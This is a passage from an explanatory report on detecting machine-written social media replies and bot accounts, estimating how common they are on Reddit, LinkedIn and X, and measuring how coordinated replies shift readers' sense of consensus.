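Cost may also limit how often a platform can use such a detector. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol at $27, or 2.7 cents each. Replies are shorter and would cost less to check, but the farm in the earlier example paid only 0.02 cents to generate one. A platform that checked every reply this way could easily spend more on checking than the farm spends on writing.

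### The record of an account

An account is easier to classify than a single reply because it provides more text. Twenty replies of 30 words, for example, add up to 600 words. To classify accounts, Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each account's messages. On the fox8 data, one of their classifiers had an AUC of 0.72 for single messages and 0.99 for whole accounts. About 20 messages per account were enough to reach 0.97. Averaging works best when all of an account's messages come from the same source, so someone who uses a reply tool only occasionally would presumably get a middling score.

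*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that does not depend on the wording of posts. Its detector uses three kinds of data about an account.

- **Profile:** the name, biography and creation date, the numbers of followers, posts and likes, and settings such as language and privacy.
- **Activity:** a string of letters that records, in order, whether each item was an original post (O), a repost (R) or a reply (P). The software compresses the string as it would a computer file. A monotonous record such as PPPPPPPP shrinks more than a varied one, so the compressed size is a measure of regularity.
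- **Post text:** scores from Fast-DetectGPT and an older detector called GLTR for every post, summarized by their average, spread and extremes and by the share of posts above a cut-off.

The language model GPT-2 converts the profile's text into numbers. A neural network then combines these numbers with everything else and labels the account human or bot.

Wang and colleagues trained and tested TRACE-Bot on two public datasets. Fox8-23 pairs the fox8 botnet with an equal number of human accounts. BotSim-24 contains 1,906 bots from a simulated social network and 1,000 human accounts. TRACE-Bot classified 98.46% of the test accounts correctly on Fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24. On Fox8-23, the published scores correspond to three missed bots and four wrongly flagged people among 456 test accounts.

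When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that its accuracy came almost entirely from the profile. With the profile alone, accuracy was the same on Fox8-23 and rose to 99.00% on BotSim-24. With only the text scores, it was 82% and 80%, respectively. The system's main novelty, using detectors of machine-written text to help find bots, therefore added little or nothing to its accuracy on these datasets.

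This may not help platforms, even though they already have everyone's profile data, because the bots in the datasets may differ from those now active. The fox8 bots all belonged to one network from 2023, so the test accounts came from the same operation as the training accounts, and many promoted the same kind of thing. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that bots that gave themselves away, as these did, were relatively easy to spot, and that detectors that do well on them may struggle with today's bots.

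The human half of Fox8-23 has a different problem because its accounts came from older research collections, some assembled between 2017 and 2019. TRACE-Bot uses creation date as a profile feature, so it may have succeeded partly by learning which collection an account came from. Something similar could explain why the profile alone was enough to identify the simulated bots in BotSim-24.

A fairer test would train a detector on one set of operators and try it on another. The TBTrackerX classifier did badly on a test of roughly this kind. Operators also adapt once a detector starts catching them, so its accuracy tends to fall without continued retraining.

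### Groups that act together

If 200 accounts make the same point about data centers in similar words within an hour, the pattern is suspicious even when each account looks ordinary by itself. For this reason, *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) argues that a group's behavior describes an influence campaign better than any one member's actions.

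A coordination test for replies divides time into windows, as *Who's in the Gang?* (2020) does. Within each window, the software records which accounts did nearly the same thing, such as replying to the same post, sharing the same link or using similar wording. It then counts how often each pair of accounts did so and compares the count with what unrelated accounts would produce by chance. It links pairs whose counts are well above that level, and accounts that form tight clusters in the resulting network may share an operator. A longer window catches accounts that act hours apart but also picks up more coincidences.

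Suppose that 10,000 posts are open for replies on a given day, and that two unrelated accounts each reply to 20 of them at random. On average, they would share 0.04 posts. The probability that they share five is about 3 in 10 billion, so five shared posts look like overwhelming evidence of coordination.

Two things weaken that evidence. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare, so about 140 pairs would reply to the same five posts by chance. More importantly, people do not choose posts at random. Fans of the same football team reply to the same posts, often within minutes of a goal, and may well use the same words.

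Researchers can reduce false matches by requiring several kinds of similarity at once. *Detecting Coordinated Activities* combines timing with more than one type of action. As the TBTrackerX replies showed, a shared contact detail is much stronger evidence than similar meaning.

Published results may make detection look easier than it is. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) notes that coordinated accounts usually make up a tiny share of all accounts in a discussion and may belong to several independent groups. Most earlier work assumed a much larger share and at most one group.

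Coordinated replies don't prove that accounts are automated. When a campaign group emails its members and asks them to answer a minister's post, hundreds of real people may reply within the hour with the same talking points. A platform needs other evidence, such as the accounts' profiles or posting software, to distinguish them from a farm. Looking for coordination also won't catch an operator who runs a single account.

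### What people notice

Platforms also rely on users to report suspicious accounts. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) examines how useful such reports are, using data from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a research platform that imitates a social network. Of 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part. They shared the platform with 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to spread political messages while avoiding an automatic detector. The bots could post, like and follow, but not reply, so the experiment is more informative about spotting automated accounts than about reply sections.

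Each day the participants listed the accounts they suspected of being bots. They never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the bots. Of the accounts that received one report, 47% were bots, as were six of the seven accounts (86%) that received four. Nobody told the participants whether they had been right, and they did not improve over the five days.

The researchers then combined the reports, giving more weight to participants who had been more accurate. The table compares the result with the automatic detectors' results.

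| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports, weighted | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.645 |
| Best detector trained only on older data | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.558 |
| Best single detector after training on the experiment's own data | 0.739 | 0.708 | 0.719 |
| Best combination of detectors | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.777 |
| Best combination of detectors and people | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.795 |

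(The table ranks methods by accuracy. The paper gives a different combination the highest F1, 0.801, but that method's own precision and recall work out to 0.743.)

People were better at spotting the experiment's bots than detectors that had not been trained on them, which is probably the fairest comparison for a new campaign. Once the researchers retrained the detectors on accounts from the experiment, the detectors outperformed people. Adding human reports to the best combination of detectors raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. As La Gatta and colleagues say, combining people and software beat either alone, but most of the gain came from retraining.

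Human reports may be more useful as training examples. In another test, the researchers retrained the detectors each day on accounts that participants had reported. This often improved the detectors about as much as retraining on the correct labels, although on some early days it made one detector worse.

Talking directly to a chatbot helps people identify it less than one might expect. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of text chats from an earlier experiment, in which a person questioned a human in one chat and a chatbot in the other, for five minutes in total, and then decided which was which. The questioners were right 55% of the time. Given the transcripts, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial text detector, was right 89% of the time.

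When the chatbot was told to play a laid-back, introverted student, the questioners' success rate fell to 40%, so they picked the chatbot as the human more often than not. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's hardly changed. The questioners knew that one of their two partners was a machine and could ask it anything, whereas someone scrolling through replies has no such warning and sees perhaps a sentence from each account.

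### How many flags are right

The studies above mostly tested detectors on data in which about half of the items were machine-written or half of the accounts were bots. Where the share is smaller, more of a detector's flags are wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 accounts. If b is the share of replies that are machine-written, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

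precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

Suppose a platform receives one million replies, 10% of them machine-written, and its detector has a true positive rate of 80%. The detector will flag 80,000 of the 100,000 machine-written replies. The false positive rate determines how many of the 900,000 human replies it also flags.

| False positive rate | Machine-written replies flagged | Human replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
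|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80,000 | 180,000 | 31% |
| 1% | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 90 | 99.9% |

The last row uses the false positive rate that Desai and colleagues measured on long documents. It shows what a detector could achieve if it worked equally well on replies, which may not be true.

A platform can always lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more machine-written replies. In the rough model of Fast-DetectGPT, a false positive rate of 1% left a true positive rate of only 8% for 30-word replies. The platform would flag 8,000 machine-written replies and miss 92,000. It would also flag 9,000 human replies, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

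How often a detector's flags are correct depends on both its error rates and the share of replies that are machine-written. If a detector catches 80% of machine-written replies and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, 90% of its flags are correct when 10% of replies are machine-written, but 45% are correct when only 1% are.

The same correction applies to detectors of automated accounts. TRACE-Bot wrongly flagged four of the 228 people in the Fox8-23 dataset as bots, or 1.8%. If it were equally accurate on a real platform where one account in 100 was a bot, only about 36% of its flags would be right.

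The best human and software combination in the DartPost study had a precision of 87%, which would also be lower on a platform with a smaller share of bots. The paper reports 305 accounts, 80 of them bots, but a detector that labeled every account a bot had a precision of 51%, so about half of the scored accounts must have been bots. On that assumption, the combination's false positive rate was around 10%. On a platform where one account in ten is a bot, about 40% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

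Detection errors do not fall evenly on everyone, although these figures imply that they do. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written replies and its errors are independent, a person who writes 100 replies has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Bao and colleagues also warn that detectors of this kind may wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often.

For these reasons a platform should not suspend an account over one flagged reply. It can wait until the text scores of many replies agree, or until the account's profile or a link to other suspicious accounts supports the scores. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that their detector should not trigger automatic bans and that a person should review any punishment. A platform might reasonably rank a flagged reply lower on weaker evidence, because this is a milder step. Even at 90% precision, the platform in the example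 would demote 9,000 replies that people wrote themselves.

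## How much of the conversation is written by machines

A detector too inaccurate to justify suspending anyone can still help estimate how many replies are machine-written. Its errors are fairly regular over a large sample, so a researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them. Many published figures are uncorrected flagged shares, the percentage of texts that a detector marked as machine-written. People often quote them as the prevalence, the percentage that actually were machine-written.

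A flagged share includes machine-written replies that the detector caught and human ones that it flagged by mistake. If q is the flagged share, p the prevalence, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of replies and has a true positive rate of 60%. If its false positive rate is 1%, then 6.8% of replies are machine-written. This is higher than the flagged share because the detector misses more machine-written replies than it wrongly flags human ones. If the false positive rate is 4%, only 1.8% of replies are machine-written. At 5%, false positives alone would account for all the flags. The true positive rate matters less here. Raising it from 60% to 80% would lower the 6.8% estimate to 5.1%.

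When replies are short, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. In the rough model of Fast-DetectGPT described earlier, the detector had a true positive rate of 8% on 30-word replies at a false positive rate of 1%. If it flagged 1.7% of replies, the formula would give a prevalence of 10%. But if the actual false positive rate were 1.5%, the estimate would be about 3%.

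### What detectors flag in old text

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Hardly any text from before then came from a modern language model, so the share of older text that a detector flags is a reasonable estimate of its false positive rate.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) shows why this baseline matters. Pew ran one detector on 490,000 English-language web pages. The share of .com pages flagged rose from 1.09% in the first half of 2021 to 9.35% in the first half of 2026, so most of the later flags are probably right. On .edu pages, the share rose only from 0.57% to 1.03%, so more than half of the later flags may be mistakes.

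*Beyond speculation* (2025), which looked for machine-written text in social media posts, notes that some of the flagged posts from 2019 and earlier may have passed through older software such as machine translators, so these flags are not necessarily errors. The posts still belong in the baseline when counting the output of language models.

The baseline can also differ between groups of people. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts and found that it flagged 1.9% of those by probably autistic users and 1.5% of those by Reddit users in general. Some of the posts were recent enough to be machine-written, so the gap may not be entirely error. If the gap is entirely error, and a detector flags 2.5% of a community's posts and catches 60% of the machine-written ones, the estimated prevalence would be 1.7% with the lower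 baseline and 1.0% with the higher one.

### Reddit

Most of the research on replies concerns Reddit, which calls them comments. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd*, collected 38 million comments posted between January 2022 and December 2024 in 51 large subreddits, Reddit's topic communities. To limit false positives, they kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, which left 9 million, and flagged a comment only if the detector Fast-DetectGPT gave a probability of 0.99 or higher that a machine wrote it.

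| Type of community | Share of the comments analyzed | Share of all flags | Highest flagged share in any subreddit and month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 29.83% | 6.33% (r/askscience, July 2023) |
| Social support | 50% | 26.73% | 7.69% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) |
| Discussion | 16% | 20.83% | 1.28% (r/politics, September 2023) |
| Identity | 7% | 17.81% | 8.46% (r/teenagers, February 2023) |
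| Chit-chat | 9% | 4.80% | 3.13% (r/funny, May 2023) |

The third column, which La Cava and colleagues label "MGT %" for machine-generated text, shows how the flagged comments were distributed among the five types of community, so it adds up to 100%. Nearly 30% of all flagged comments were in information-seeking communities, which doesn't mean that machines wrote nearly 30% of the comments there. The column can't be used by itself to tell how common flagged comments were in any type of community.

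The detector flagged no more than 1.28% of comments in any discussion subreddit in any month, so it flagged at most about 18,600 of the 1.45 million discussion comments. Discussion subreddits accounted for 20.83% of all flags, so the detector flagged at most about 89,000 of the 9 million comments overall, or just under 1%. The "peaks of up to 9%" in the paper's abstract were rare exceptions.

La Cava and colleagues call their estimate very conservative and think the true prevalence is higher. A threshold of 0.95, they note, would double the estimate. They may be right, but a lower threshold also lets in more false positives, and even a threshold of 0.99 does not mean that 99% of the flags are correct. The study gives neither error rate for Reddit comments, so nobody can apply the correction formula to its results.

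Some of the flags look like mistakes. The detector was flagging comments in r/teenagers before ChatGPT existed, including at least 50 in April 2022. The researchers read these early examples and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to primitive text generators. A simpler explanation is that teenagers were pasting the same phrase over and over. Fast-DetectGPT looks for predictable words, and repetition makes a phrase predictable. If teenagers did write these comments, the study's highest peak, which is in the same subreddit, may also be partly an error.

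The figures for original posts have a similar problem. The highest flagged share was 7.53%, in r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022, but ChatGPT was available for only about a third of that quarter.

The length filter, which removed 76% of the comments, is a bigger obstacle for anyone interested in ordinary replies. A comment of 250 tokens has about 190 words, while the bland replies that end with a question are seldom longer than a sentence or two. The study therefore measured long comments, and the machine-written share of short ones could be higher or lower. Language models tend to be wordy, which would make machine text more common in long comments, but reply farms have good reason to keep their replies short.

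Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested whether machine-written text was filling the gap left by people who had stopped using Reddit for advice. They scored 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25 without using a threshold, and compared communities where a chatbot could plausibly answer the questions, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with hobby communities such as r/knitting.

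They did not label any comment as human or machine-written. They calculated how much the average detector score had changed in the informational communities and subtracted the change in the hobby communities:

extra change = (informational, later − informational, earlier) − (hobby, later − hobby, earlier)

If a detector always scores one community's writers too high, the error appears in both periods and cancels out. To convert the result into a share of comments, the researchers divided it by the gap between the average scores of human replies and replies they had language models write. The gap for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 1.15 points, so an extra change of 0.115 points would mean the machine-written share rose by 10 percentage points more in the informational communities.

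Machine-written comments had apparently not increased faster where people ask for information than where they discuss knitting. The extra change where people ask for information was −0.065, a relative fall of 5.7 points. A second detector, Binoculars, gave a fall of only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +2.2).

This is good evidence against a large difference between the two groups, but it doesn't show that machine-written comments are rare. If their share had risen by 10 percentage points in both groups, the calculation would give zero. Both detectors were poor at recognizing some models. On replies written by GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in 2026, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.55 and Binoculars 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The study also left out comments under 200 characters, which removed more than half of the comments in the informational communities and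 nearly three quarters in the hobby ones. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore describe their detector results as limits and consistency checks, not as an estimate of how much machine-written text there is.

### What people see as they scroll

The most direct figures for 2026 come from Pangram, which sells an AI text detector. Its Chrome extension checks posts as people scroll past them, and some users agreed to share the results. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* describes the resulting dataset of 1,002,627 posts and replies from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit, each at least 50 words long.

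The detector classified 98.1% of Reddit replies as human-written and flagged the other 1.9%, compared with 11.6% of original posts. PPC Land puts the number of Reddit replies at roughly 265,000. Pangram puts the detector's false positive rate at 0.01%, in which case nearly all of the flagged replies were at least partly machine-written. If the detector also caught 60% of machine-written replies, the prevalence would be 3.2%. If its false positive rate on Reddit replies were instead 1%, the prevalence would be 1.5%. The prevalence is low in both cases, at least among replies of 50 words or more.

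On LinkedIn, the detector flagged between 19% and 26% of comments as machine-written, at least ten times the share for Reddit replies. PPC Land doesn't report this share, but it can be estimated from other figures. The detector flagged 13.8% of the whole dataset, and LinkedIn supplied about a third of the items and 62% of the flags, so about 26% of LinkedIn posts and comments combined were flagged. PPC Land reports that original posts there were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be machine-written, so the share for comments alone could be as low as 19%, depending on the mix of posts and comments. When Pangram compared items of similar length, however, LinkedIn comments were slightly more likely than posts to be machine-written.

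LinkedIn, where people use their real names, has much more machine-written text than Reddit, where users are anonymous. But many of the flagged LinkedIn comments may come from people who had a model polish their replies, rather than from reply farms. LinkedIn promoted its own AI writing tools for years. Reddit also removes a lot of spam, so its readers may never see many of the automated replies that people try to post there.

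The flagged share on X was 10.0%, but this covers the whole platform, including long articles, nearly a quarter of which the detector classified as fully machine-written, so it could be a poor guide to replies. Pangram did not cover Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and there appears to be no public measurement from 2026 of machine-written replies on any of them.

Everyone in the sample had chosen to install an AI detector. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the figures are therefore a lower bound, because such people are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. This is plausible, but the bias could also inflate the figures, because people whose feeds are full of machine-written posts have the most reason to install a detector.

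Researchers at Rutgers University may get a better sample by recruiting participants themselves. Their Chrome extension, *Social AI Feed Detector*, records posts of at least 250 characters that consenting participants see on X and LinkedIn, and sends them to Pangram for scoring. Because of the length limit, it too will miss most short replies.

### Platform counts and personal estimates

The large numbers that platforms publish are mostly counts of what they have blocked or removed. Fortune (2026) reports that LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day. Those comments never reached a reader, and LinkedIn didn't say how many others got through or how many comments people write in a day. Similar limits apply to the count of 42,000 reply accounts that X removed in July, which Search Engine Journal covered. A larger count could mean more bots or just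 better detection.

Nikita Bier, an executive at X, wrote that no technology could fix the replies under a cryptocurrency account "because 80% of crypto is simply bots", BeInCrypto reports. Bier gave no method and did not say whether the 80% referred to accounts, posts or replies. He was arguing for letting users restrict who can reply to them, and the remark reads more like exasperation than measurement.

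Users sometimes say that 90% of the replies they get are from bots. They may well be right about their own posts, but the share depends on what a person posts about, so one account's replies are a poor guide to X as a whole. Nearly all the replies to the TBTrackerX bait seem to have come from bots, but the researchers had chosen the keywords to attract them. A person who often posts about crypto wallets attracts bots in much the same way without meaning to, while someone who posts about gardening could see very few.

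Personal estimates also depend on how well people recognize machine-written text. In the chats that Hager and colleagues reanalyzed, the questioners did little better than chance.

### Grok's replies

Grok is a disclosed bot on X, and everything its account posts is machine-written. It is a rare case in which researchers can identify machine-written replies from the account ID alone, without a detector.

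Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 452,045 posts that Grok made on X between March 7 and May 28, 2025. X's API limits how many results one search returns, so each search covered one minute of posts. They then looked up the post that had prompted each reply. After they removed threads that Grok had started and pairs in which either post had disappeared, 169,137 pairs remained.

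Although Grok certainly wrote the posts in the sample, they can't show what share of all replies on X come from Grok. Because of the search limit, the 452,045 posts may be only part of Grok's output, and the researchers had no count of all replies on X over the same 12 weeks. They were studying how people use Grok, so they didn't need that count.

The sample shows that machines' share of replies can differ greatly from their share of what people read. The median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, and Bobek and colleagues conclude that the reader was mostly the person who had asked Grok the question. If a platform had a million machine replies with 44 views each and a million human replies with 4,400 views each, machines would have written half of the replies but received only about 1% of the views.

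Researchers could also use the Grok replies to test detectors on real text from a platform. The share of these replies that a detector flags is its true positive rate on Grok. The detector might do worse on a reply farm, because the operator can tell the model to sound like a tired parent or a hockey fan.

### What a sound estimate would require

The most careful recent estimate of machine-written text concerns web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found that about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. They measured their detectors' false positives on pages from before 2022 and true positives on texts of known origin, and let the error rates vary with language, among other things. This matters because one of their detectors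 caught only 15% of the machine-written text in a test on languages other than English. Their 95% interval, from 22.9% to 24.4%, includes uncertainty about the detectors' errors as well as sampling error.

The same method could work for replies if a platform gave researchers four things:

- **A random sample of all replies from a given period.** It should include short ones and ones that the platform later removed.
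- **Human-written replies for comparison.** Replies from before November 2022 would do, if they match the new ones in language, length and subject.
- **Recent replies that are certainly machine-written.** These should come from several models, and preferably from reply farms that the platform identified by evidence other than the text.
- **View counts and account records.** With these, researchers could estimate the share of views as well as the share of replies, and could begin to separate automated reply accounts from people who use AI to help them write.

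The sample would not have to be very large. If the true prevalence is 2%, the true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate is 1%, then 10,000 new replies and 10,000 old ones would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. At X's price of half a cent per post, 10,000 replies would cost $50. But an outside researcher who searches through the API does not get a random sample and will miss whatever X has removed. La Cava and colleagues had 38 million comments and still could not estimate the prevalence, because they lacked the error rates.

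Text alone may never be enough to estimate how many short replies are machine-written. If a detector catches 8% of machine-written replies, as in the rough model, and 10% of all replies are machine-written, the same 20,000 replies would give a margin of more than four points. Visokay and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out pages with fewer than 500 characters, which a study of replies cannot do. Researchers could instead combine all the replies from each account, as Trokhymovych and colleagues did, and estimate the share of accounts that post machine-written text.

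The comparison with old replies will also become less reliable over time. People who read a lot of machine-written text may start to write like it, and a detector would then flag more human replies than it did in 2022. Researchers would need new replies that they had watched people write, which are much harder to collect than old posts.

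## How machine-written replies change what readers think others believe

Machine-written replies can mislead people by agreeing with each other under a single post, even if they are rare across the platform. Someone who opens a thread and finds ten accounts making the same complaint will probably conclude that many people share it. This estimate of how many others hold an opinion is called perceived consensus. The conclusion is reasonable if ten people wrote the replies, but not if one reply farm runs all ten accounts.

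### What ten agreeing replies are worth

Suppose a town is considering a parking charge, and a reader wants to know whether the charge is popular. If it is, each person who replies has a 60% chance of supporting it. If it isn't, the chance is 40%. A supportive reply is then 1.5 times as likely if the charge is popular, so it should multiply the reader's odds by 1.5. When n people reply independently, the factors multiply:

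new odds = old odds × 1.5^n

Ten supportive replies multiply the odds that the charge is popular by about 58. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, should end up about 94% sure.

If one operator wrote all ten replies, the last nine add no evidence, so the reader should raise the odds by a factor of 1.5 at most, which moves the probability from 20% to 27%. If that operator is a farm hired to support the charge, it would have posted the same ten replies whether or not anyone else liked the charge, so they should not change the reader's estimate at all.

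Real people are not fully independent either, since they follow the same news and read each other's replies. A common approximation for the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, ten genuine replies are worth fewer than four independent ones and should multiply the odds by roughly 4, not 58.

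Readers seldom know whether a farm is at work, but a small suspicion should matter a great deal. Ten independent people would all support a popular charge only 0.6% of the time, and an unpopular one 0.01% of the time. A farm produces unanimity every time. If the reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a farm wrote the whole thread, the ten replies should multiply the odds by

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6^10) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4^10) ≈ 1.6

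This is barely more than the weight of one genuine reply. By the same arithmetic, ten sincere supporters lose most of their weight once readers allow for a slight chance that they are fake.

### Whether readers discount a repeated source

In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when seemingly separate endorsements come from one source. They showed participants mock social media posts from different news outlets about genetically modified crops. Everyone first read one post in favor and one against, then three rounds of three posts that all took the same side. Half of the participants saw a different expert cited in each of these later posts, while the other half saw the same expert cited every time in different words. After each round, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

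The first experiment, with 132 people in the analysis, used posts that favored the crops, and the second, with 146, used posts that opposed them. The results were similar. By the end of the first round, confidence had risen about equally in both groups. After that, it kept rising among people who saw different experts, but leveled off, without losing the early gain, among those who kept seeing the same one. People did discount the repeated expert, but only after treating the first few repetitions like independent endorsements.

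In earlier studies, people discounted repetition even less. In the four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the articles relied on one source as when each had its own. The 200 participants in *Social influence and informational independence* (Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, 2020) were also insensitive to whether sources depended on each other. Connor Desai and colleagues point out that most such experiments used only three or four endorsements, perhaps too few for people to notice the repetition.

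These results probably understate how well a reply farm can hide repetition. In the experiments by Connor Desai and colleagues, the shared expert's name appeared in every post, and the researchers excluded people who misremembered which experts they had seen. A farm gives each account its own name and picture, so its readers are in much the same position as the participants who saw ten different experts, whose confidence never leveled off. However, strangers in a thread have less authority than experts, and the ratings measured belief in the claim rather than perceived consensus.

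Repeating a claim may make it more believable even if the repetitions all come from one account. *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio, 2024) reports three experiments with 718 people in total. Participants read news headlines, some of them three times, and then rated how true those headlines and some new ones were. Repetition raised belief by about the same amount whether the wording varied or stayed the same, and whether one account or several had shared the headline. The likely reason is that familiar ideas are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. If so, one persistent spammer could make a claim as believable as a farm could. But the finding may not carry over to reply sections, because participants saw the headlines one at a time among unrelated ones, while agreeing replies appear next to each other and readers can see at a glance that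 several names agree.

### Experiments that measured perceived consensus

The clearest evidence that comments change perceived consensus predates language models. In *Science by social media*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019) analyzed responses from 393 American adults recruited through a survey company in 2014. Each participant read a blog post that either accepted or rejected human-caused climate change, followed by ten comments under ten invented names. The comments either all accepted climate science or all rejected it, giving four combinations of post and comments.

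Participants then estimated how many of every 100 readers supported the post's argument. The average estimate was about 64 when the comments agreed with the post and 48 when they disagreed. This 16-point gap was almost the same for both posts. Agreeing comments also made participants themselves somewhat more favorable to the argument.

The effect is substantial, but much smaller than it would have been if people had taken the comments at face value. Someone who knew nothing about the readers' views and treated the ten commenters as a random sample of readers would estimate support with a standard formula, (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k of n commenters agree. That gives 92% after ten supportive comments and 8% after ten critical ones, a gap of 83 points. The participants' estimates shifted about a fifth as much.

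Participants may have realized that commenters aren't typical readers. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.06% of users of the website of NPR, the American public broadcaster, left comments. Some participants barely read the comments, and one spent two and a half seconds on about 1,000 words. Most effects were stronger among the 183 who read at a plausible speed. The experiment had no group that saw mixed comments or no comments, so its results can't separate the positive effect of agreement from the negative effect of criticism.

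In *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, Zerback and Töpfl (2021) came closer to a real campaign by testing astroturfing, which *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021) defines as the use of sock puppets, bots or websites to create a false impression of widespread public support. Zerback and Töpfl found that just a few astroturfing comments could bias readers' impressions of public opinion in the intended direction. They also tested three ways of preparing people in advance, but only one worked, and its effect was short-lived.

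Unlike the two experiments above, *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested machine-written text. It used posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 election was stolen and the other that elites had planned the COVID-19 pandemic. Activists had spread both claims by pasting identical messages from many accounts. The researchers had ChatGPT reword the messages and showed 1,200 people sets of ten posts. In one group, seven of the ten posts repeated a message verbatim. In another, the seven were paraphrases of one another. A control group saw posts without the repeated messages.

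| Comparison | Difference in perceived consensus | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased messages against control | +1.73 | 0.25 to 3.21 |
| Verbatim messages against control | +1.20 | −0.28 to 2.68 |
| Paraphrased against verbatim messages | +0.53 | −0.96 to 2.02 |

Dash and colleagues emphasize that paraphrased repetition raised perceived consensus while verbatim repetition did not. Only the paraphrased messages had a statistically significant effect, but the direct comparison in the last row shows no significant difference between the two. The experiment is evidence that machine-paraphrased repetition can raise perceived consensus, but not that it raises it more than copying and pasting does.

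If the scale ran from 0 to 100, as the width of the intervals suggests, all of these effects are small. One reason may be that many participants already knew about both campaigns. In exploratory analyses, the paraphrases had a larger effect on people who were less familiar with the topic, and on Republicans. Another reason may be that participants recognized the messages as attempts to persuade. They rated the writers' intent to persuade at more than 5 out of 6, with almost no difference between paraphrased and identical posts.

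### Bots in news comments and on a small social network

Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, tested bots in an actual comment section. They asked 176 Americans to judge whether political news stories were real or fake. A control group saw three comments by people under each story. A second group saw three human comments and three by bots running on GPT-4o. For a third group, the bots replied to the human comments. The bots always argued for the wrong answer, calling real stories fake and fake ones real.

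Both kinds of bot lowered the participants' accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 12 percentage points. They also made people less willing to share real news, and the separate comments did this more than the replies. Willingness to share fake news didn't change significantly, so the bots did more to discredit true stories than to promote false ones. *Power of the Crowd*, which draws on more than 170,000 observations, found that human users can also make true news seem less accurate by posting wrong "corrections" on social media.

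The control group saw half as many comments as the other two groups, so some of the loss of accuracy could come from having more to read, or from seeing three more misleading comments, whoever wrote them. A fairer control would have shown six human comments. Lu and colleagues also didn't ask participants how many people they thought believed each story, so the results can't show whether the bots worked by creating an impression of consensus or by supplying arguments.

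The bots misled participants mainly when a story conflicted with the participants' politics. Lu and colleagues suggest that the bots were then arguing for what participants wanted to believe. That explanation fits the real stories, which the bots encouraged people to dismiss, but not the fake ones, because the bots defended those and participants would presumably have preferred to reject them.

All of these experiments measured people's reactions minutes after they read the messages. For *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) instead built a small social network, Magpie Social, where Americans discussed politics for at least half an hour a day over three days. They ran it in three different weeks with different participants, 311 of whom completed the study. In one week the researchers did not intervene. In the other two they secretly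 ran six accounts, which published 100 prewritten posts with either left-wing or right-wing talking points, making up less than 5% of all posts. The accounts never replied to anyone, much like those in the political network that Linvill and Warren studied.

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Right-wing accounts against control | Left-wing accounts against control |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' political beliefs (higher is further right) | +1.32 | +0.14 (not significant) |
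| Where participants placed themselves relative to the country (higher is further right) | −2.17 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| How far Americans agree with each other politically | −4.61 | −4.30 (not significant) |

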